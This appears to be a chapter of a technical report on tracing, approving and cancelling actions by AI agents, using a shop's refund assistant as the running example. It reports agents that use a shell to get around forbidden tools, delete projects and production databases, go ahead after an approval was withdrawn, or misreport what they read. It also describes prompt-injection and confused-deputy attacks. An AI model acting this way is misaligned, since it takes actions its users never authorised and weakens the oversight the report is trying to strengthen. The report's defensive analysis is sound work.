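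The most common specific fault in the harness, with 77 reports, was a rule that covered one tool but not another that could do the same thing. A user would forbid the agent's file-reading tool from opening a file, and the agent would read the file with a shell command. The online shop would have the same fault if it capped `issue_refund` at 50 dollars but also gave the assistant a general database tool that could write refunds straight into the ledger.

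In 80 of the 105 reports involving user review, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompts did not tell the user what would happen. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The researchers attribute much of the automatic approval to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. Strict settings can also lead users to turn off protections. One user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

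These incidents all involved agents working with files, mostly on programmers' own computers. In 42% of the reports, the harm spread beyond the project the agent was working on, which suggests that the boundary around a task is often weaker than users assume. The study did not look at payments, emails or hosted databases. Recovery was easy in 31% of the reports, often because of version control, but the shop has no equivalent way to undo a refund or an apology it has already sent.

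### What incident reports cannot show

A team can't use these sources to estimate how often agents cause damage, because nobody has counted the sessions in which they caused none. Suppose, for illustration, that people ran 50 million agent sessions during the study period. The rate would be about 3 incidents per million sessions if the 158 confirmed incidents were the only ones, but about 3 per 1,000 if only one incident in 1,000 became a public report, and the study is compatible with either rate.

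Comparisons between products and over time have the same weakness. Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 reports and Copilot in 28, but this may reflect how many people use each one and where they complain about it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience identified 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions by AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Chandler cites these cases as evidence that such behaviour is increasing, but a count like this also rises when more people use agents or more of them post about it.

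The percentages also depend on who chooses to report. Users who never discover the damage cannot report it, so the 83% figure for users who noticed immediately is probably too high. Zhong and colleagues point out that the cases with unaware users came from security researchers. The 40% figure for unrecoverable harm could also be too high, because someone who has lost a dissertation has more reason to write about it than someone who restores a file in ten seconds.

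Journalists select further, favoring the more dramatic version of an incident. Nolan (2026) covered the DataTalks.Club case on 18 March under the headline *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, almost three weeks after AWS had restored the database. The television story was in doubt from the start, and Euronews (2026) phrased its first-day headline as a question, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality*. A rogue AI deleting a season makes a better story than a failed backup, and that version circulated for five days before Priestley's correction.

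People who write first-hand accounts usually have something at stake. Crane had a business to protect, had contacted lawyers and was inviting reporters to get in touch. In his post, he complains that Railway's chief executive had not responded publicly, although he also quotes the chief executive's reply on X. Railway had customers to reassure. Its spokesperson blamed a "rogue customer AI", and Abdelwahab's post recommends Railway's own agent and MCP server as safer ways to connect. Neither company's interest makes its account false, and both agree about the broad token, the single call and the missing delay, so those are the most reliable parts of the story. Grigorev's account is more persuasive than most because he includes the warnings he overruled.

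Incident databases do not always include later corrections. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. In November 2026, its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still listed "significant data loss" and did not mention the recovery. *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* likewise omitted the AWS restoration. Anyone using these entries to estimate how often such damage is permanent would wrongly count both losses, which support engineers had reversed by the end of April.

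## Tracing an action to user, model, plugin and configuration

The shop's support manager asked the assistant to refund 40 delayed orders, including order 1182. A week later, that order's customer wrote to ask where the money was. The accounts showed a 50-dollar refund for order 1128, which had arrived on time. The payment system's only entry for that refund was "support, 14:07, 50 dollars".

The entry is accurate but nearly useless. The shop can identify the user, model, plugin and configuration behind the payment only if a program recorded all four at 14:07, because any of them may have changed since.

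### What the record has to hold

Each tool call needs a record of its own, with at least these fields.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| User and task | The verified identity of the principal, and the text of the task they authorised |
| Model | The exact version that generated the call |
| Plugin | Its name and version, and a hash of the tool's schema (its name, description and inputs) |
| Configuration | A version number or hash for the system prompt, the permissions and the settings |
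| Arguments | What the model asked for, and what the harness actually sent |
| Result | The tool's raw response, including errors |
| Approval | Who or what approved the call, when, and what the approver saw |
| Correlation identifier | One value shared by every record of the same job, in every system the job touches |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text or code. Changing one character gives a different hash, so the shop can quickly tell whether two calls ran under the same prompt. The shop can't recover the prompt from the hash, so it also has to keep the text of every prompt version.

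The harness should log the model version named in the provider's response, if there is one, rather than the version in its own settings. The two can differ, as they did when a safety system switched a developer's session to another model. A customer of a hosted model can't hash the model itself, so they have to trust the provider's version name.

Tracing an action to the plugin is harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each tool to a version, a schema hash and the registry it came from, and checking the permissions again whenever these change. It also warns of "implementation drift", in which a tool's behaviour no longer matches its schema. A schema hash would not reveal this, but if the plugin runs on the shop's own machines, the shop can hash the code as well. If it runs on someone else's server, the shop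 has only the version the server reports and the results it returns.

The configuration includes more than the system prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes also hashing the rule files the agent loads and any memories it recalls (notes it saved in earlier sessions). *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes versioning the policies that allow or deny calls and logging those versions too. Without a logged version, the shop could see that a rule allowed the refund but not what the rule was on that day.

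The log needs two entries for a call's arguments because a harness can change them before running the call, for example by cutting an 80-dollar refund to 50. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) keeps the proposed action and the executed one in separate fields, and also records the environment in which the action ran, such as staging or production. In tests on synthetic incidents, queries on the structured fields returned only relevant events. When unstructured logs were searched by text, about one in 77 results was relevant to the question of which safety rule had checked an action, and one in 13 to the question of which agent had delegated it.

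Approvals are easy to leave out of logs. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could flag risky kinds of action but could not apply rules that depended on earlier events. Shah and Kathrotia would also record how many times the harness has used each approval, so that if a manager approves one refund and the harness runs it twice, the records of both runs can be traced to the same approval.

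The harness should record all of this in a store that the agent cannot modify. Shah and Kathrotia recommend this because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Text inside a tool's result is no more trustworthy than the model's account. In the replay experiment, a single planted line caused a simple check on where data came from to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the call that produced it fixed the problem.

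### One wrong refund, four possible causes

With these fields, the shop can investigate the refund to order 1128. There are four plausible explanations.

| Cause | What the shop finds | Deciding field |
|---|---|---|
| The manager mistyped the number | The task itself lists order 1128 | User and task |
| A colleague had added a mistaken note to the system prompt: "1182 was re-entered as 1128" | The task lists 1182, the call asks for 1128, and that day's prompt contains the note | Configuration |
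| The model swapped two digits | The task lists 1182, the call asks for 1128, and nothing the model had read mentions 1128 | Model version, once the shop has excluded the rest |
| A plugin update changed how the tool reads order numbers | The call asks for 1182, the result shows 1128, and the plugin's version changed that morning | Plugin version |

If the call contains the right number, the error happened after the model made the call, and changing the prompt won't fix it. If the number is wrong, the model may have swapped digits or followed a colleague's mistaken note in the configuration. Both errors produce the same arguments, so without the configuration in the log, the shop would blame the model for the colleague's edit.

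An error by the model is the hardest to establish because the shop has to rule out the other causes first. It has to check every result the model had read, since a customer's delivery note could also have mentioned 1128. The shop can then use the model version to see whether similar mistakes cluster on one model.

If the tool returned only "done", the shop would not see the plugin's error. It would need the payment system's own entry for the refund, which the correlation identifier links to the call.

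### Why a shared account destroys attribution

The login "support" is a service account, which belongs to a program or a function instead of a person. Suppose the assistant, a nightly script and three employees all use it. The payment system records the same name for each of them, so nobody can tell from its log who issued a refund, however long the shop keeps it. The harness's log helps only with calls that passed through the harness. A refund without a matching record there could have come from the script, an employee or someone who stole the password.

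Such accounts are common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, who could choose several answers. Of these, 43% said their organisation's agents used shared or generic service accounts, 36% said agents had dedicated identities, and 31% said agents operated under a human user's identity.

Lending the assistant the manager's own login is arguably worse, because the log would then show her name beside actions she may never have seen. *AI Identity* (2026) calls this impersonation and groups it with broad, permanent API keys as practices that destroy accountability.

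### Delegated credentials, step by step

A better credential names both the user and the agent. OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act for someone without their password, supports this through an "on-behalf-of" token. In the shop it would work like this:

1. The manager signs in, and the shop's identity service issues a token in her name.
2. The assistant has a credential of its own. It presents both to the identity service and asks for a new token for the payment system.
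3. The service issues a token with two separate fields, `sub` (the subject, here the manager) and `act` (the actor, here the assistant). It limits the token to what this job needs, perhaps refunds of up to 50 dollars for the next ten minutes.
4. The payment system checks the limits and logs both names.
5. If the assistant passes the refunds to a second agent, that agent gets a narrower token, good only for the 40 listed orders. It can't read customers' addresses or close accounts, even if the assistant can.

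The narrowing in the last step is called attenuation. Each agent in the chain may receive the same permissions as the one before it or fewer. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a limit on the chain's length. A value of zero means the agent may not pass on its authority, and a value of one allows a single handover.

Current practice falls short of this. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary OAuth permissions are coarse. A permission such as `email.send` does not specify a recipient or a task. An extension lets a token carry details of a particular transaction, but the payment system has to support them. Someone also has to translate "refund the delayed orders" into exact limits, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that this choice may depend on a model. Cryptography can stop later agents from widening the limits, but it can't correct limits that were too wide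 at the start.

Recording the chain of actors behind an action does not reduce their permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth tokens can list a series of actors in nested `act` fields while every actor keeps the full permissions. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, states instead that exchanging one token for another leaves no record of the original chain. Both may be describing real systems, since the format allows nested `act` fields but doesn't require them. A team can check whether its own agents' tokens record the chain by inspecting the token that reaches the last tool.

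*AIP* also objects that only the identity service can narrow an OAuth token, so an agent has to go back to it at every handover. Some other tokens, such as macaroons, let the holder add restrictions without asking anyone. *SentinelAgent* (2026) proposes a chain of tokens, each containing a hash of the one before, that must begin with a human user. These designs seem sound within one organisation, but *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every system in a chain across several organisations verify who the original person was.

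### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for their own purposes. Surapani and colleagues give an example with several agents. A user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The assistant passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out the restriction that the job was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment tool accepts the call.

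The log would look normal, as it did for the procurement agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's example, because every identity in it is correct. If the token had included the read-only limit, the payment tool would have refused the call. Without that limit, the task text in the user field is the best evidence that the user asked only for a summary.

### Authorisation, cause and responsibility

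"Attribution" can mean identifying who authorised an action, what input caused it, or who is answerable for it. In the invoice case, the user authorised a summary, a stranger's message caused the payment, and the person answerable may be whoever connected the finance agent without a limit.

Credentials and approvals partly establish who authorized an action. A digital signature can prove that the holder of a key approved something. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that a person understood and intended the particular effect, which more cryptography cannot provide. If the manager approves "process the delayed orders", her signature is as valid for the wrong refund as for the correct ones.

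Investigators usually have to work out the cause of an action afterwards. Logs list events in order, but Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that the order isn't enough to tell which output fed which call. An agent may use a result from 30 steps earlier, and two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. The researchers' program reconstructs the connections by looking first for exact matches, such as a file name that appears in one result and in a later argument. It keeps weaker, inferred links separate. The evaluation is at an early stage and uses ten logs, in which the researchers marked 234 connections by hand.

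*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) argues that one action can have several sources, depending on what the auditor wants to know. In the paper's example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The source is a rule about the number of passengers if the auditor asks which policy justified the cancellation, and the customer's message if the auditor asks where the reservation number came from.

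One benchmark contains 1,396 questions about tracing agent behaviour, built from simulated agent sessions. The questions cover which policy was behind an action, where an argument came from, how an earlier failure spread and what led to unsafe behaviour. Each has one correct source step. A language model proposed the answers and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the answers they both examined.

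Their method does not need access to the model that acted, so it suits teams that use a hosted model. Three small open models each process the session. For each question, a program compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number. It measures how strongly each part of the session affects each small model's preference between the two, and gives more weight to parts that relate to the question. If all three models rank the same step first, that step is the answer. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their top candidates.

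The combined method identified the correct source for 64.5% of 1,041 held-out test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models compared, did so for 60.4% when given the session and asked directly. The combined method took 7.4 seconds per question, against 10.5 for the fastest commercial model. Both approaches recovered the complete chain of steps between source and action only about 30% of the time. The large models compared were no longer the strongest available, so the four-point lead may not last.

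An auditor who relied on this method alone would blame the wrong step about one time in three. The method is more useful for narrowing a search. One of the small models, used alone, placed the correct step among its top five candidates 87% of the time, and a person can read five steps quickly.

Sessions with several agents are harder to trace. Liu and colleagues also tested their method on Who&When, a collection of failures by teams of agents. It identified the step responsible in 23.8% of the automatically generated cases, compared with 19.1% for random guessing, and in 15.5% of the hand-built cases, compared with 4.2% for guessing. Shah and Kathrotia cite 14.2% for the best of the first three methods that researchers tried on this collection. With accuracy this low, keeping a good record of each handover between agents is more useful than applying sophisticated analysis to a poor record.

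The shop could also test a suspected cause by rebuilding the session on a copy of its systems, removing the suspicious delivery note and checking whether the model still makes the same call. The test takes several runs because a model can act differently on identical input, and it is possible only if the shop stored the prompt, the results and the versions.

Logs cannot establish who is answerable for an action. Liu and colleagues caution that their chains do not assign responsibility to individuals, and respondents to Baron's survey disagreed about who is usually responsible when an agent does something unintended. Of those respondents, 28% named security or IT, 25% named developers and 18% named business or product owners. Only 6% named the user who started the task, and 15% were unsure. The shop can avoid this argument by naming an owner for the assistant before the assistant issues any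 refunds.

### Why the agent's own explanation is not a record

An agent's own explanation of what it did, like the one Crane asked for after the PocketOS deletion, is weak evidence of the cause, though it is the quickest to get. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the links in a log by whether the harness observed them, an analyst inferred them later, or the agent merely declared them. Declared links are the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions.

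The same applies to the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which Wang and colleagues treat as another output of the model, not an observation of the computation behind the action.

Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Khan and colleagues would record the agent's goals, plans and confidence, so that a monitor can detect when the agent drifts from its task. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out. They object that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. A team that keeps the reasoning could reasonably use it as a source of leads, if the team stores the text separately and labels it as the model's own account.

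### Making changes to the log visible

An attacker who takes over an agent, or an employee who edited the wrong prompt, may want to erase the evidence. A tamper-evident log makes changes to its records detectable but doesn't prevent them.

The usual way to detect altered records is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone alters record 57, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 58. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that stores one record per line in a text file. A short program recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

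Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends periodically copying the latest hash to a separate store where nobody can overwrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when two organisations are in dispute and had not already agreed on a third party to trust. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough, and it is probably enough for the shop too.

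In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history, with no false alarms, roughly as expected from the mathematics. But the chain covers only what reached the log. A call that bypasses the recorder leaves no gap in the chain, and an attacker who controls the machine can write false new records that link correctly to the old ones. The shop can catch some of this by comparing the log with an independent source. If the bank shows 41 refunds and the log has 40, one refund bypassed the recorder.

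Even basic protection seems to be rare. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper evidence or signatures in published descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

Computing the hashes adds very little delay or data. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 microseconds and 512 extra bytes per event, so the shop's 123 calls would add about 63 kilobytes. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained recording was 93 times slower than adding items to a plain list but still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core.

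The text takes up far more room, partly because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each of the 123 calls adds 1,000 characters, storing the full conversation with every call takes about 7.6 million characters, compared with 123,000 for storing each message once. A harness can avoid the repetition by keeping one copy of each message and referring to it by its hash.

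Privacy is the more serious drawback. Each result from `look_up_order` contains a name, an address and delivery notes, so a complete log becomes a second customer database, which auditors and engineers may read more freely than the first. Surapani and colleagues call such logs high-value targets. Passwords and tokens can also end up in arguments or error messages, where anyone with access to the log could copy and use them. The harness should remove these secrets before writing the record and store an identifier in place of each token.

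Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which a person can compute only with a secret key, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The key is necessary because short values are easy to recover from ordinary hashes. Someone with a list of hashed order numbers could hash every number from 1 to 9999 and see which ones match.

*aiAuthZ* computes its hash chain from hashes of the content, so the chain still verifies after a customer's data is deleted. When the retention period ends, a program erases the encrypted text and leaves the hashes. The shop could then prove that it decided on a refund at 14:07, but could no longer find out why. It therefore has to choose a retention period long enough for complaints to arrive, and a company under the EU AI Act's logging duty must choose at least six months.

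Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with a different key, so that an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can read only those three. But the keys for a batch all derive from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example through a court order, can read the entire batch.

### How many organisations can trace their agents

The most widely repeated figure on this subject is that 28% of organisations can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, based it on a survey with 285 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

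According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" across all environments. Strata narrows this to a "human sponsor" on its own site, and Surapani and colleagues repeat that wording. Tracing a refund to the login "support" might count as tracing it to a system, so the share that can always trace an action to a person may be below 28%.

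Another 46% can trace actions in some environments, 9% cannot do so at all and 16% are unsure. Because nearly half of the respondents have partial accountability, Surapani and colleagues go too far when they infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments.

In Baron's survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance conducted a few months later with a similar question, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator, but only 25% agreed strongly, close to the earlier 28%. The higher overall agreement probably owes more to the question's wording than to rapid progress. Only 32% said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, which also sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write it.

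Both surveys' sponsors benefit if tracing looks difficult. The surveys recorded what respondents believed about their own systems, and no respondent had to trace an actual transaction. The shop could do that in an afternoon by choosing ten of last month's refunds and trying to name the person, model version, plugin version and prompt behind each.

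## Previewing, approving and cancelling an action

A complete log would let the shop work out why order 1128 received a refund meant for order 1182. With a preview, the manager could catch the wrong number before the 50 dollars leaves the shop's account, but only if the preview shows enough detail for her to notice the mistake.

### Five kinds of preview

| Kind | What the manager might see | What it can leave out |
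|---|---|---|
| Plan in words | "I will refund the 40 delayed orders and email each customer an apology" | Whether the calls will match the plan |
| Raw call | `issue_refund(order=1128, amount=50)` | Whose order it is, and any earlier refund |
| Dry run | "This refund would succeed" | Anything the tool does not simulate |
| Difference between old and new state | "Order 1128, delivered on time. Refunded: 0 dollars now, 50 dollars after" | Effects in other systems |
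| Staged change | A list of 40 unsent refunds that she can edit | Effects that begin only on release |

A plan in words is the easiest preview to read and the best place to spot that the model has misunderstood the job. Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, describes a travel assistant that responds to a cancelled flight with a four-step plan, from cancelling the old booking to emailing the new itinerary. The user can proceed, edit the plan or handle the matter personally. Yocco suggests a target of more than 85% of plans accepted without edits, but the acceptance rate is hard to interpret because users also accept plans they haven't read.

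The model writes the plan, so the plan can differ from the calls that follow. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. They caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's own description and 98% when they saw a display that trusted code had built from the call.

A raw call specifies an operation exactly but often doesn't show its consequences. Abdelwahab reproduces the request that deleted PocketOS's database, and it contains little more than the word `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`. Someone who read that line beforehand could not have learned from it that the volume held a company's live bookings or that its backups would disappear too.

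In a dry run, the tool works out what an action would do without saving any changes. The tool itself has to support this, because a harness can't simulate another company's payment system. The result can also be wrong if the data it's based on is wrong or incomplete, as the DataTalks.Club incident showed.

Some checks take fewer resources because they never contact the live system. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that examines a shell command's syntax, program name and options before the command runs. The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. It can catch typing errors, but it would pass a correctly written command to delete the wrong folder.

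A diff shows the old and new values side by side, so the manager can see that order 1128 arrived on time and needs no refund. Staging goes further by preparing the change in a separate place. Railway's dashboard, for example, collects changes to a project and shows a diff, and nothing takes effect until the user presses "deploy". But staging protects only against changes that go through it, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's data bypassed both the diff and the staging step by calling the API directly.

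*Cordon* (2026) describes a trade-off in the timing of checks. A check before the tool runs can prevent harm but can examine only the request, while a later check can examine more of the real effects but may come too late to prevent irreversible ones. Staging avoids much of this trade-off for files and databases, where a change can exist before it goes live. Email cannot be staged this way unless the organization builds an outbox for unsent messages.

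### Why an accurate display can reveal little

A command's effect depends on its surroundings as well as its text. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about faults that vendors have since fixed in three agent products. In 12, the product went beyond what the user had approved, though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed.

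In several of these cases, the display showed the command accurately. A user of the agent OpenClaw could approve `sh ./script.sh`, but the command would run different code if something rewrote the script first. Another approved command could start a different program after a change to PATH, the list of folders where a computer looks for programs. In two further cases, the display left out some of the command's arguments.

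The preview should show both the command and what it refers to. For a script, this means its contents, and for a shell command, the folder it runs in and the program's full path. For a refund, it means the customer's name, the delivery date and any money the shop has already refunded.

### Letting the model propose and other code apply

Even a good preview is of little use if the model can make the change without it. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes a design that prevents the model from changing the company's customer-support records without a preview.

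1. The harness filters the tool list before the model receives it. The model can read records and call `propose_change`, but `patch_record`, the tool that writes, is not on its list.
2. The agent finds the fault in a customer's record and proposes a correction, which appears in a Slack thread with "Approve" and "Reject" buttons.
3. A member of an authorised group decides. The approval counts only in the thread that contains the proposal, and in the stricter version the approver must be a different person from the proposer.
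4. The backend, which is ordinary code, reads the record again and compares it with the values that the proposal expected. If they differ, it rejects the change.
5. Otherwise, the backend applies the change.

The company calls the filtering in step 1 its most important decision. Even if the model ignores its prompt, it has no tool to write with. But the design works only if the model has no other route to the data, such as a shell or a general database tool, and Zhong and colleagues found that such routes are common.

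LegalZoom accepts that every change has to wait for a person, and that requiring two people is hard for a small on-call team. It leaves its agent for production incidents out of this approval flow because the incident process cannot reliably bring up a Slack approval when it needs one. That agent is read-only by default when it runs autonomously. The design is persuasive, but the account gives no figures on how often staff reject a proposal or how often the second reading catches a change.

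### What an approval has to cover

Approving a tool is different from approving a specific call to it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who approves her assistant's next use of an email tool. An injected instruction causes the assistant to use that approval to send her private data to an attacker, so her own reply fails because the approval has already been used. If Alice approves the exact message instead, the injected call goes through only if it would send that same message.

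Approval by tool is nevertheless common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists LangChain's approval function and ChatGPT Actions among the systems that work this way. Online payments in the European Union follow a stricter rule, which Kodathala and colleagues take as a model. The payer's code is valid only for the amount and payee shown on the screen, and changing either invalidates it.

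*Agenra* (2026) uses permits that each cover one operation with one set of arguments. Each permit works once, and the call uses it up even if the tool fails. This may annoy a manager who has to approve a failed refund again, but it stops the harness from repeating a payment without a new approval.

The state that the approver saw must also be unchanged when the action runs. The usual method is a version check, in which each record has a number that rises with every edit. The preview stores that number, and the system rejects the write if the number has changed. Althoubi's tests on code show what can happen without such a check. When files had shifted by a single line, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of them, while edits that quoted the text to replace failed without corrupting the file.

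The check and the write need to be one indivisible step. If a program reads the record, finds it unchanged and then writes, another program can still edit the record between the check and the write. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the check inside the service that makes the change, and adds that a single approval must satisfy every condition.

Suppose the manager approves a refund when an order is at version 7. A colleague then edits the order, creating version 8. The manager approves that version too, then withdraws the second approval. No approval still in force covers version 8, so the refund should not be paid. A program could pay it by mistake if it checks separately whether any approval is in force (the first is) and whether any approval matches version 8 (the second does).

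Agents don't reliably notice such changes on their own. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which somebody withdrew an approval or altered a condition partway through. The prompt stated that both the approval and the condition had to hold. Without any notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. The models had no way to discover some of the withdrawals or alterations, but the two models also went ahead in 8 and 9 of the 14 runs where their tools could have revealed one. A clear notice reduced the totals to 1 and 0, but a smaller model, Gemma 4, still went ahead in 10 of 36 runs.

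Common frameworks don't necessarily check that an approval still applies when the tool runs. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval code matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list, and the coding agent OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval or the outside state at that point.

An approval also needs an expiry time. This limits how stale the manager's information can become, and it helps when one service stores approvals and another makes payments. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first service gives the second a single-use reservation for one exact payment. If the manager then withdraws approval, the reservation can still be used until it expires, so a five-minute limit restricts that risk to roughly five minutes.

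Finally, the model must not be able to produce the approval itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a harness that marks messages typed by a person to distinguish them from everything else the model reads. The shop could accept approvals only from a button behind the manager's login, so that a delivery note claiming she has approved a refund would not count as approval. A second model may act as the reviewer, provided that the first model cannot write the reviewer's answer.

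### When the harness does not wait

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what six agent frameworks do during an approval pause. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. The other five can ask beforehand, but they held back only the call that needed approval. Any other calls in the same step ran while the person was still deciding.

In the shop, the assistant might request a refund and an apology email together, with only the refund needing approval. The email could then tell the customer that the money is on its way before the manager rejects the refund.

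Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the five. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did. In tests with live models, on tasks written to make the problem possible, an action ran before the approval request was answered in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem may be uncommon in everyday use. A team can test for it by pairing a call that needs approval with a harmless one that doesn't, then waiting a minute before answering the approval request.

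### How an MCP tool asks a person

Until July 2026, an MCP server that needed an answer partway through a call sent a question to the application and kept the call open. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead pauses by ending the call, and the application then makes the call again.

1. The harness calls a tool, for example to delete some files.
2. The server returns a result of type `input_required`. It contains a question and usually a `requestState`, a block of data recording where the server left off.
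3. The harness puts the question to the user.
4. The harness sends the original call again under a new identifier, with the answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
5. The server checks both, then finishes the job or asks for more.

No call stays open during the pause. If the server has changed nothing before asking, the user can cancel by never answering.

Handing the server's notes to the application is risky because the application could alter them. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a tool that asks "Delete 3 files?". If the `requestState` records step 1 and the three file names, a malicious application could change it to step 2, after the confirmation, and substitute a different file. The specification therefore requires servers to protect the data against tampering whenever it affects what a user may do. It also recommends binding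 the data to the user, a short expiry time and a hash of the original request.

This provides much of what a valid approval needs, but the server has to enforce single use itself because the listed measures do not guarantee it. The server also has to check file versions, since the digest covers the request but not the files' current contents. The application may gather the answer "from the user or other sources", so a "yes" does not prove that a person saw the question. If an application cannot ask at all, Körbächer advises the server to refuse the operation.

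### Cancelling before, during and after an action

To cancel calls before dispatch, the harness has to discard every waiting call and withdraw the related approvals. Joshi's basic rule is that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop. Joshi's harness passed tests of that rule but failed the wider checklist item on stopping, which suggests that a stop has to cover many paths.

A stop button may not stop the work by itself. When a user presses the stop button in Slack, Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* notifies the app, which is responsible for stopping the work and confirming that it has stopped. If the app ignores the event, the work continues.

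A cancel request sent after a call has started may arrive too late to stop the action. If the payment system completes a refund 300 milliseconds after receiving it, and the manager's cancel request arrives at 350 milliseconds, the customer already has the money even though both systems worked correctly.

Whether cancellation stops a tool also depends on how the tool runs. *Airlock* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Agents SDK can interrupt an asynchronous tool the next time it waits for something, but lets a synchronous one run to the end. In all five Python frameworks that Khan tested, a tool running on a separate worker thread could complete its action after the caller had learned of the cancellation. In some of them, the same could happen after a timeout.

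CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* documents another framework, which can stop an agent immediately, after the current model response or after the current tool calls. Waiting for the tool calls avoids leaving one half-finished, but it also means that a call already running will take effect. The framework reports separately when the agent ended before the cancellation took effect, so the user does not mistake a completed job for a cancelled one.

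Sending a cancellation message in MCP does not guarantee that the action will stop. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives one "should" stop processing, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the message if it does not recognise the request, has already finished or cannot cancel the work. If a response arrives anyway, the application should ignore it. That response may be the only notice that a refund went through, so the shop should look up the payment before telling anyone that the refund was cancelled.

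Over a web connection, the application cancels a request by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A network fault can therefore cancel a refund by accident, or leave it running but lose the response. In both cases, the shop doesn't know whether the refund went through and should check before retrying.

The rule for cancelling long jobs is looser. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* covers calls that return a task number and finish later. A server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but "is not obligated to actually stop the work", so the task can still end as "completed". The application may stop tracking the task once it has requested cancellation, but a shop that wants to know whether money was transferred should keep the number and continue checking.

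An action can't be cancelled after commit unless the system has a built-in delay, such as Railway's 48-hour soft delete. The shop could hold refunds and emails in an outbox for ten minutes, and cancelling at any point in that time would stop them. Yocco recommends displaying the time limit, for example "Undo available for 15 minutes".

### What keeps running after the model stops

Stopping the model prevents new decisions but does not recall work it has already handed to other systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and watches the local program exit. However, a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker on another machine uses it to complete a reservation.

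| Step | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The other system acknowledges a cancel | It accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work under way, and tasks that this work has started elsewhere |
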